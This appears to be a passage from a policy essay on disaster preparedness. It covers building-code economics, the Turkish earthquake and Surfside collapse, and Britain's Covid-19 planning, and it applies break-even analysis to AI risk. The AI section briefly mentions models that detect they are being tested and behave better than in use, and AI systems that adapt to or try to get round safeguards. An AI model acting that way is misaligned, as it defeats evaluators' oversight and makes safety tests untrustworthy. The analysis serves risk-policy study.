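A performance-based code specifies how a building must perform. It might require that people can leave the building alive after shaking expected about once in 475 years, and that the building does not collapse in shaking expected about once in 2,475 years. Designers can use any structure they can show, by calculation or testing, will meet the requirement. This allows new methods, but the government needs staff or contractors who can judge whether the calculations are sound.

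Risk-targeted rules base the strength a building needs on an acceptable chance of collapse. In 2010 the main American standard for structural loads set that chance at 1 per cent in 50 years for ordinary buildings in most of the country.

In an invented example, two towns each experience strong shaking once in 2,500 years on average. Half of these events are extreme in the first town, compared with one in twenty in the second. A building of a given design has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in an extreme event and a 10 per cent chance in any other strong one. Its chance of collapse over 50 years is then about 0.6 per cent in the first town and 0.24 per cent in the second. A rule based only on the 2,500-year shaking would treat the towns alike, although people in the first face two and a half times the risk.

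### What the standards return

The most quoted evidence on the value of codes is *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), a cost-benefit study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress set up. It estimates that adopting the 2018 International Codes brings $11 of benefit for every $1 of cost. ENR's *Adopting Latest Codes Helps Mitigate Natural Hazards, Study Says* (2019) explains that the comparison is with places that still use codes from the 1990s, so the ratio measures the value of updating a code rather than of having one at all.

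The researchers modelled the damage buildings would suffer under each set of rules, and counted other losses as well as repairs. BD+C's *Hazard mitigation provisions in codes save lives and protect property* lists deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress, business interruption and insurance premiums among the losses avoided. The table, from a National Institute of Building Sciences summary, gives the benefit in dollars for each dollar spent.

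| Measure | All hazards | River flood | Wind | Earthquake | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt current codes | 11 | 6 | 10 | 12 | – |
| Build to a higher standard than the code | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Strengthen existing buildings | 4 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Strengthen utilities and transport | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | – |
| Federal mitigation grants | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Going beyond the code returns $4 per dollar spent, compared with $11 for adopting it, as one would expect if codes already require the cheapest improvements. A government therefore cannot use an average ratio to decide how much more to spend, because each additional dollar usually buys less. The International Code Council and an insurance industry institute, which both have an interest in stricter codes, helped pay for earlier editions of the study. The US housing department funded the 2019 edition.

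FEMA's *Building Codes Save* (2020) reports a smaller figure because it counts less. FEMA examined 18.1 million buildings constructed after 2000, one plot of land at a time. For each, it estimated the average annual loss, which is the expected damage per year averaged over years with and without disasters. It then subtracted this from the expected loss for the same building under the older code. The savings totaled $1.6 billion a year, and FEMA expects them to reach nearly $3.2 billion a year by 2040 as more buildings go up.

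In the national results of FEMA's *Building Codes Save*, hurricane winds account for $1.1 billion of the annual saving, floods for $484 million and earthquakes for $60 million. The earthquake saving is only about $25 a year for each of the 2.4 million buildings concerned. It may be low partly because the places with the most earthquakes already had strict rules before 2000, and FEMA counts only what the newer codes added. FEMA (2021) stressed in a later briefing that the figures cover only damage to buildings and their contents. They leave out lost business and deaths, and preventing deaths is the main purpose of earthquake codes.

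The savings are also concentrated in Florida. The International Code Council cites a FEMA estimate of more than $1 billion a year for the state, which would be over 60 per cent of the national total. The home builders' trade association, NAHB, objects in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) that FEMA understates the extra cost of building to the newer codes. Its members bear some of that cost, but the objection is fair, because a saving of $1.6 billion does not show that codes are worthwhile unless their cost is also known.

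The best evidence comes from insurance claims. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) used ten years of paid claims to estimate that the Florida code had reduced windstorm losses by up to 72 per cent. The code saved about $6 for each extra dollar of construction cost and paid for itself in roughly eight years. An earlier version of the study gave figures of $5 and ten years, so the result changed little in revision.

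The claims cover 2001 to 2010, a decade that included the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Homes built under the new code were newer, and new roofs tend to survive wind better than old ones, so it is harder to isolate the effect of the code. Still, this study uses losses from real storms, while the national studies rely on model predictions. All three suggest large benefits, and even if the smallest benefit-cost ratio for adopting a code were considerably overestimated, the benefits would still exceed the costs.

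### Codes that nobody enforced

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck southern Turkey and northern Syria about nine hours apart. They killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey alone. Turkey had a modern earthquake code, revised in 2018. Many of the collapsed buildings were older than the modern rules, but some were only a few years old.

An earthquake near Izmit in Turkey killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, and the government responded by requiring private firms to inspect new buildings. But until 2019, a builder could choose and pay the firm that inspected its work, so a firm that found too many faults risked losing customers.

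Successive governments had also granted construction amnesties, which let owners legalise buildings that broke the rules. Under the 2018 amnesty, an owner paid a fee and accepted responsibility for the building's earthquake resistance, which nobody had to check. The amnesty removed a reason to strengthen or demolish unsafe buildings, and it encouraged builders to expect another amnesty later.

In some places the ground shook harder than the code assumed, so poor enforcement does not explain every collapse. The town of Erzin, in one of the worst-hit provinces, reported no deaths. Its mayor credited a refusal to allow illegal building, while geologists pointed to the firmer ground.

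Florida offers better evidence that enforcement matters. In *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code*, Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017) tested whether losses also depended on how thoroughly local officials applied the state's rules. The statewide code had a much larger effect than local enforcement, but local enforcement reduced losses further. The International Code Council puts the additional reduction at 15 to 25 per cent.

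### A visible collapse with a hidden cause

At about 1.20 a.m. on 24 June 2021, much of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, near Miami, collapsed and killed 98 people. The collapse was as visible as Nam says such events are, but the building had been dangerous for much longer. Federal investigators later found that parts of the pool deck, built in 1981, had never been as strong as the code of the time required. Water had also been damaging the concrete for years.

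An engineer partly detected the defect in 2018, when he warned the owners' association about major structural damage below the pool deck, although he did not say the building was about to fall. The owners argued over a repair bill that grew to about $15 million, and the main structural work had not begun when the building collapsed. Under the time test, detection took 37 years and decision took almost three more. Relatives and survivors later won a settlement of more than $1 billion, which shows that liability after harm can do little when the people who need to act do not believe the danger is close.

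Miami-Dade County already required owners to have buildings recertified after 40 years, and this building was just reaching that age. After the collapse, the county strengthened its programme, and Florida required earlier inspections of tall blocks of flats statewide. Both changes were reactive, and they address a general weakness of codes, under which an inspector checks a building once, when it is new, although people may live in it for a century.

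Existing buildings are the most expensive part of the problem. If a city replaces 1 per cent of its buildings each year, a new code will cover only about 18 per cent of the city's buildings after 20 years. The rest stay as they are unless somebody pays to strengthen them. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that worthwhile improvements to existing American buildings would cost $520 billion and save $2.2 trillion.

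A return of about four to one is good, but the person who pays may not receive it. When a landlord pays to strengthen a block of flats, the tenants gain most of the safety. A 2015 Los Angeles law requires owners to strengthen old concrete buildings of a type prone to collapse within 25 years. The long deadline makes the cost bearable, but people will still live and work in some of the weak buildings until about 2040.

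### Why governments still underspend

Governments prepare too little given how well preparation pays, and Healy and Malhotra (2009) blame voters for this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in almost every American county. Relief spending was money paid after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences, which disaster planners would call prevention.

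The study compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national trends in each election. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Healy and Malhotra used the same data to estimate how much preparedness spending reduced damage. Counties where this spending rose by 1 per cent had about 0.1 per cent less damage in the next four-year election cycle. Because damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, while preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged only $670 million, the reduction was worth $7.37 for each extra dollar spent. After accounting for benefits in later years, interest and the gradual wearing out of defences, they estimated a return of about $15.

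Politicians had been spending in line with what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief in the years before the 1988 election to 5 cents in the years before the 2004 election, and most of that 5 cents went to firefighting grants related to terrorism.

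Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness spending. Short memories did not seem to be the main one, because voters responded about as strongly to spending over three years as to spending in the final year. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending rarely goes to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell from the data whether voters would reward it if it did.

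The often-repeated $15 figure is uncertain. The study's margin of error for the four-year return runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect further projects to return less if governments do the most urgent ones first. The study covers one country and mainly presidential elections, and voters may treat a governor or a mayor differently.

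Other researchers are less pessimistic about voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports political scientist Michael Bechtel's finding that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they lack experience of disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support. These findings could be consistent with the election data, since people may approve of flood defences but not change their vote over them.

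Large disasters change priorities for a time. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians voted by 64 per cent to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, though experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their main concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for wording alone to explain.

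### The break-even test

For a hazard with no reliable probability, a government can turn the usual calculation round and ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a programme to pay. Let *C* be the programme's yearly cost, *L* the loss from the disaster, *f* the share of the loss that the programme would avert, and *p* the yearly probability of the disaster. The programme pays if

*p × f × L > C*

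A programme that costs $1 billion a year and would prevent 10 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster loss saves $100 billion if the disaster happens, so it pays if the yearly probability of the disaster is above 1 per cent. Officials only need to agree on whether the probability is above that threshold, not on its exact value.

The answer depends heavily on the other two numbers. This table gives the break-even probability for the same $1 billion programme under different assumptions.

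| Loss | Averts 1% | Averts 10% | Averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Never pays | 100% a year | 20% a year |
| $100 billion | 100% a year | 10% a year | 2% a year |
| $1 trillion | 10% a year | 1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| $10 trillion | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.02% a year |

A government that misjudges the share of losses averted by a factor of ten makes as large a mistake as one that misjudges the probability by the same factor, though people who argue about AI tend to focus on the probability. For a response programme, the share averted also depends on the time test. A team that would halve the damage whenever it learned of an incident in time, but learns in time of only one incident in five, averts 10 per cent of the loss.

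*Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a RAND report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger published in October 2025, applies break-even analysis to AI. It examines the conditions under which the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response would justify their costs, for incidents ranging from industrial accidents to human extinction. This is more modest than the National Institute of Building Sciences' estimate that a code returns $11 for each dollar spent, because a break-even analysis identifies only what someone must believe to support a programme.

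For the most extreme losses, even low probabilities can justify heavy spending. The economist Charles Jones argues that a 1 per cent risk would justify "economically large and meaningful" action (described in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If a life is valued at $10 million, a little less than American agencies commonly use, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A programme that removed only a hundredth of that risk would still be worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the United States. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the interests of people in the far future.

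These calculations depend on the money reducing the risk, and a safeguard that never becomes law prevents no losses. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts had limited optimism about whether most were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on.

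### What AI lacks

For an earthquake code, geologists estimate the probability of an earthquake, engineers test how much damage a stronger design prevents, and property records give the value at stake. Nobody can yet supply comparable figures for a severe AI accident. The more basic gap is the lack of a hazard curve, which shows how often events of each size are likely to occur. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes partly from small ones, because most regions have about ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 for each one of magnitude 6. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson says that moderately damaging AI incidents may become fairly regular. If so, researchers could count them, but nobody knows whether the frequency of smaller AI accidents can be used to estimate the frequency of severe ones.

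Earthquake faults also behave much the same from one century to the next, whereas developers release new AI models every few months and give them new kinds of work. Last year's incident rate may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. Unlike an earthquake, an AI system or a criminal can also adapt to a safeguard. Jackson notes that insurers may struggle to price AI risks for such reasons, as many feared they would with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

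AI also lacks agreed tests. Windows for the parts of Florida most exposed to hurricanes must all pass the same test, in which a laboratory fires a nine-pound length of timber at them at about 34 miles an hour. AI is harder to test because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and may then behave better than it would in use. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare validated safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases resemble performance-based design, and it is similarly hard to find officials who can judge them.

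A good test still needs a threshold for passing. Engineers use a target of a 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years, and the nuclear industry has its own limits on acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI developers compare their technology to nuclear weapons while discarding the safety thresholds developed in the nuclear age. Choosing a threshold is partly political, because someone has to decide how much risk the public should accept and in return for what. The paper on Chinese policy compared AI safeguards to fire-resistant building codes, but the comparison overlooks how much work fire engineers have already done on tests and thresholds.

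California also lacked a hazard curve in 1933, but it required a sideways strength of 2 per cent because that was cheap and clearly better than nothing. Some of the measures in Jackson's paper could serve as similar rules for AI agents, such as an hourly limit on the orders an agent can place, narrow permissions, and a way to run essential services without AI. An inspector could check each one without knowing the probability of a disaster. The rules would probably help most against ordinary accidents, and much less against a person or AI system actively trying to get round them.

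## Pandemic plans: whether preparing for one threat helps against another

Building codes protect against hazards that engineers have measured, such as wind and earthquakes. Health officials may have to prepare for a disease that does not exist yet, so they rely on capacity built for one threat to help against another. Covid-19 tested this in Britain, which had spent years planning for a pandemic of a different disease.

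### What a delay costs

An outbreak grows exponentially when each infected person infects more than one other. If cases double every *d* days, the number after *t* days is

*N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d)*

The table shows how many times larger an outbreak becomes while a government waits.

| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks' delay | Four weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 645 times |
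| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

No outbreak keeps growing like this, because people start to avoid one another and those who recover usually gain some immunity. But growth in the early weeks can come close to it, and that is when a government has the most options. Suppose a country has enough contact tracers to follow up 500 new cases a day. With 20 new cases a day, doubling every three days, it has two weeks before the tracers can no longer keep up. After that it needs a blunter and more expensive measure, such as closing schools or telling everyone to stay at home.

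Under the time test, then, an epidemic has several deadlines. Each cheap remedy stops working at some point, and the next one costs more.

### Spread before symptoms

Officials see an outbreak late even when everyone does their job. Suppose a new disease kills 1 per cent of those it infects, about three weeks after infection. The first death suggests that roughly 100 people had caught the disease three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in those three weeks, so about 12,800 people have been infected by the day of that death. Only widespread testing would have revealed these infections sooner.

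Isolating the sick also works less well when a disease spreads before symptoms appear. Fraser, Riley and colleagues showed in 2004 that its success depends on how many people each patient infects and what share of them are infected before the patient feels ill. They estimated this share at under 11 per cent for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, and at 30 to 50 per cent for influenza.

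If each case would infect 2.5 others and 10 per cent of infections happen before symptoms, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appear leaves 0.25 new infections per case, and the outbreak dies out. For Covid-19, He and colleagues studied 77 pairs of people in which one had infected the other, and estimated the share at 44 per cent. Perfect isolation would then leave 1.1 infections per case, and the outbreak would keep growing. The margin of error ran from 30 to 57 per cent, or 0.75 to 1.4 infections per case, so isolating the sick might have been just enough or clearly too little, and real isolation is never perfect. To be confident of stopping the disease, officials also had to find people who had been exposed and keep them at home before they felt ill. That takes laboratories, tracers and legal powers, and few countries had enough of them.

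### Two plans and the gap between them

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for human disease: an influenza pandemic, which would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, and an outbreak of any other new infectious disease, which would make about 2,000 people ill and kill 200. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000.

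The smaller scenario was based on SARS, which had killed nobody in Britain. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which implied that a new disease other than influenza would stay small.

The committee's caution was fair, as was the priority given to influenza, which remains the biggest predictable pandemic risk. Hallett rejected the further claim by some witnesses that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable black swan, because SARS and then MERS, a related disease that appeared in Saudi Arabia in 2012, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause severe outbreaks.

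Mengesha and colleagues blame the influenza plan's failure on symptomless transmission. That can't be the whole explanation, because influenza spreads this way too, as Hallett records in a comparison of past epidemics.

| Disease | Widespread infection without symptoms | Share of cases that die |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2009–10 | Yes | 0.01–0.02% |
| SARS, 2002–03 | No | 9.6% |
| MERS, from 2012 | Not at first | 34.3% |
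| Ebola, 2013–16 | No | 62.9% |
| Covid-19 | Yes | 0.67–1.18% of infections |

Britain's approach to diseases spread by people without visible symptoms was to treat the sick and manage the deaths. It planned to contain deadly diseases that spread mostly from visibly ill people, but only on a tiny scale. After Ebola, the health service in England set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Neither approach covered Covid-19, which spread like influenza but was deadly enough to be worth containing like SARS.

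The planners' deeper mistake was their strategy rather than their choice of virus. They assumed that a pandemic on the scale of their worst case could not be stopped, a weakness that a severe influenza pandemic might also have exposed. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed, but thought it sensible to also have a plan for when everything else fails.

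Official risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly said that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two health agencies had written, one for SARS and one for MERS. She was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, defended the use of so few scenarios. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her unit did not have the staff to work through many kinds of pandemic. The system was supposed to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly when something unexpected happened. This is close to the reasoning behind capability-based planning, and it is sound up to a point. But planners who derive their list of capabilities from a disease they do not expect to stop will leave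 out mass testing.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 people expected to die. It therefore could not test whether anyone could stop the disease early.

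Its report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand quickly enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed considerable help to take them.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017. They agreed to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways of controlling transmission, and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home. Covid-19 raised much the same questions three years later. In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up the exercise, but its work plan left out all three tasks.

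The board produced some results, including a draft pandemic bill. Its staff then moved to preparing for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union without a deal. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial committee above it did not meet after February 2017. Before Covid-19 arrived, Hancock had been told about Cygnus and the board, and this had reassured him. In 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still unfinished.

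Ministers told the Inquiry that planning for Brexit had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, learned how essential supply chains worked and stockpiled medicines. This is plausible, but the same work had displaced preparation for a pandemic. Hallett concluded that the emergency system could prepare for one crisis only by neglecting another.

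The draft bill was more clearly useful. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. Nam's advice to have legislation ready before a crisis worked here, although ministers imposed the first lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law.

A smaller exercise might have helped more than Cygnus. In February 2016 health officials had rehearsed for MERS in Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak growing from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, and discussed quarantine in hotels. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody was assigned to carry out the actions, and the briefing paper and the work on quarantine were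 never completed.

Hallett also criticised the organisation around these plans. Too many bodies shared responsibility, the only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and planners gave too little thought to people who were already poor or unwell. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Her ten recommendations included a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, red teams from outside government, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, the recommendations are meant to work together.

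### What the delay cost Britain

The Inquiry turned to the response itself in November 2025. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month", in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no emergency meetings. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, testing was so limited that ministers did not realise how far the virus had spread. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than they had thought. The government advised people to keep apart on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

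The Inquiry found that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, or roughly half the deaths in the first wave. If cases had been doubling every three days until the lockdown, a week's delay would have multiplied them by five, and acting earlier would have prevented about 80 per cent of the deaths. The modelled effect is smaller, probably because people had already begun to change their behaviour before the order. The estimate comes from a model of events that did not happen, so the exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that the delay led to many more deaths.

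The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. This matters to people who oppose emergency restrictions, because a government that acts late may end up imposing the measures they most dislike. The Inquiry rejected the view that the lockdown was a mistake, because little else could have worked by then.

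The UK's four governments took about a year to learn by trial and error to act in time, even though the pandemic kept producing new evidence. In autumn 2020, ministers in Wales were advised on 5 October that further restrictions were needed, but didn't introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. England imposed weak measures and then a second lockdown in November. Scotland moved faster, with strict local measures, and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. When the Delta variant appeared in spring 2021, all four governments delayed reopening in time to vaccinate more people.

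### Countries that had already had a warning

South Korea's MERS outbreak began in May 2015 with one man who had returned from the Middle East. It infected 186 people, mostly in hospitals, and killed 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people, but they were slow to trace contacts and at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which angered the public.

The government then changed the law so that investigators could obtain phone location and card payment records during an outbreak. It gave the disease control agency more authority and a 24-hour emergency operations centre. It also created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. Hallett also credits South Korea with building spare isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories. In December 2019 the country's disease control experts rehearsed an outbreak of an unidentified pneumonia in a family returning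 from China.

Taiwan had gone through something similar with SARS in 2003, when the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. In 2004 it opened a permanent health command centre, and it changed its disease law so that one body could direct ministries during an epidemic.

Reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, reached the outside world on 31 December 2019, and the three governments acted on them at different speeds.

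| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health checks on arrivals from Wuhan | 31 December | 3 January | 22 January |
| First confirmed cases announced | 21 January | 20 January | 31 January |
| National stay-at-home order in 2020 | None | None | 23 March |

Taiwan had its epidemic command centre running on 20 January, a day before its first case. South Korea invited companies to develop tests a week after its first case, promised them quick approval, and authorised the first test on 4 February. By mid-March it could run about 15,000 tests a day. Britain had by then stopped tracing most contacts because it had too few tests. Public Health England, the agency in charge, had never planned for mass testing, and it took a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease to mean a few hundred cases.

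By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900. The UK had recorded more than 70,000.

Not all of this difference came from preparation. Taiwan is an island, its government distrusted official information from Beijing, and people in both places were used to wearing masks. Both responses also had flaws. South Korea's tracing intruded on privacy, because local authorities published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them. The country's human rights commission objected. Taiwan was slow to obtain vaccines, and hundreds of people died in an outbreak there in 2021.

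Canada's experience suggests that a small disaster is not always enough to prepare a country for a larger one. It had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with 44 deaths, and set up a national public health agency in response. But it later let some of its capacity lapse. By 2019 its system for spotting foreign outbreaks had stopped issuing alerts, and some 15,000 Canadians had died of Covid-19 by the end of 2020.

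South Korea and Taiwan prepared in reaction to a smaller disaster that society could bear, so it is hard to treat reaction and preparation as alternatives. Their preparation was useful because the next disease resembled the last one. This supports Wildavsky's trust in learning from error. But such learning seems to have a limit, because other governments had access to the same lessons and mostly did not use them. Britain's health agency had concluded in 2005 that tracing and quarantine could control an outbreak like SARS even without a vaccine or a rapid test. Governments are evidently less likely to change their budgets after reading about an outbreak elsewhere, or rehearsing one, than after living through one.

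A disaster may also teach different people different things. After Covid-19, many American states limited their governors' emergency powers.

### The ranking that put Britain second

In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index with the research arm of The Economist. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth, and Taiwan was not included. The average score was about 40, and the organisations warned that no country was fully prepared.

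President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. Within months, it looked unreliable. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index scores did not predict results in wealthy countries. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no useful link between higher scores and quicker detection or fewer deaths. Some researchers found that countries rated as better prepared had more deaths.

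Differences in age and in the counting of deaths seriously distorted these early comparisons. Covid-19 was far more dangerous to older people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. These countries also tend to count deaths properly, while many poorer countries missed most of theirs. A country with a young population and incomplete death records could therefore seem to have done better than it had.

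Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct both faults by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting them for each country's age structure. With these changes, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Several of the researchers worked for the organisation behind the index or had helped to create it, which is a reason to want an independent replication but not evidence that they are wrong.

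A large 2022 study in The Lancet had also adjusted for age and under-reporting, across 177 countries, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings could both be correct. Either way, the index seems to be a weak guide to how a particular country will perform.

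A likely reason is that the index relied largely on published information, such as whether a country had a plan or a law. It could record that Britain had a pandemic strategy, but not that ministers would virtually abandon it. Clarke's complaint about oil spill plans applies here too, since a score based on documents partly measures how good a country is at producing them.

### How the international alarm works

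The International Health Regulations are the treaty that obliges countries to warn one another about outbreaks. Once reports of an urgent event reach national officials, the government has 48 hours to assess whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

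Together these deadlines allow three days, which is how long a fast epidemic takes to double. But the three days start only when national officials hear of the event, so a local official who doesn't report it can delay the whole process.

WHO's director-general decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting an expert committee. The committee met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, a month after the first public reports. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every three days would grow about a thousandfold in that month.

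However, an earlier declaration might not have helped much. Many governments did little in February and acted only around 11 March, when WHO began to use the word "pandemic". The declaration allows WHO to make recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. It does not start any specified action, so it is not strictly a trigger.

Amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, could overwhelm health systems, and needs rapid international action. They also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its duties under the regulations. Countries remain free to decide how to respond when WHO raises the alarm. The United States, which had ranked first for preparedness, rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, so it is now outside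 part of the warning system.

WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its central bargain, countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies reserve 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute, at least half of them as donations. Negotiators left the details to an annex, which they were supposed to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. Chatham House complains that important parts are missing or non-binding, including commitments on fair access to vaccines and on paying for preparedness.

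The same Chatham House chapter treats the response to Covid-19 as a failure that governments must not repeat in an AI crisis. Governments argued over where the virus came from and whom to blame, people distrusted the experts, and WHO could not compel anyone to cooperate. An AI accident could lead to the same problems if its cause were uncertain and it embarrassed the country where it happened. AI has no general equivalent of the health regulations, so governments may not have an agreed deadline for reporting an accident.

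### Vaccines in 100 days and a new exercise

In 2021 Britain proposed the 100 Days Mission to the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The aim is to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of WHO declaring an emergency. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 307 days after the declaration, which was already extraordinarily fast. Scientists could move that quickly because research on SARS and MERS had shown which part of a coronavirus to target. Oxford researchers had been developing a MERS vaccine with the same technology they then used for Covid-19.

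The mission tries to repeat this advantage by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. About 25 families are known to infect people, so the task is large but finite. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that vaccines within 100 days could have prevented about 8 million deaths from Covid-19. Governments would still need to slow the disease in the meantime, because cases that double every three days would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in theory to turn a single case into more than 8 billion.

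In autumn 2025 the UK government held its own test, Exercise Pegasus, which took place in stages and involved all four nations. The government described it as the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Hallett's report suggests judging it against the gaps in earlier British exercises, none of which had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, and which had involved too few local organisations. She also wants every exercise to produce findings within three months and, within six, an action plan that names who will do what. The UK government has promised a public dashboard to track its response to the Inquiry's second report. If it did the same for Pegasus, people outside government could see whether it was failing to act on the lessons, as it had with many of those from Cygnus.

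### What carried over

Some of what governments had built for other threats turned out to be useful against Covid-19, and some did not.

| Capacity | Built for | Use against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's laboratories and tracing powers | MERS | Central to the response from the start |
| Taiwan's command structure | SARS | In operation before the first case |
| Britain's draft pandemic bill | Influenza | Basis of the Coronavirus Act |
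| Britain's extra staff and medicine stocks | A no-deal Brexit | Some use, according to ministers |
| Coronavirus vaccine research | SARS and MERS | Saved months of work |
| Britain's protective equipment stockpile | Influenza | Partly useful, but it contained no gowns |
| Britain's specialist isolation beds | Ebola, MERS and similar diseases | Far too few |
| Britain's antiviral drugs | Influenza | Almost none |

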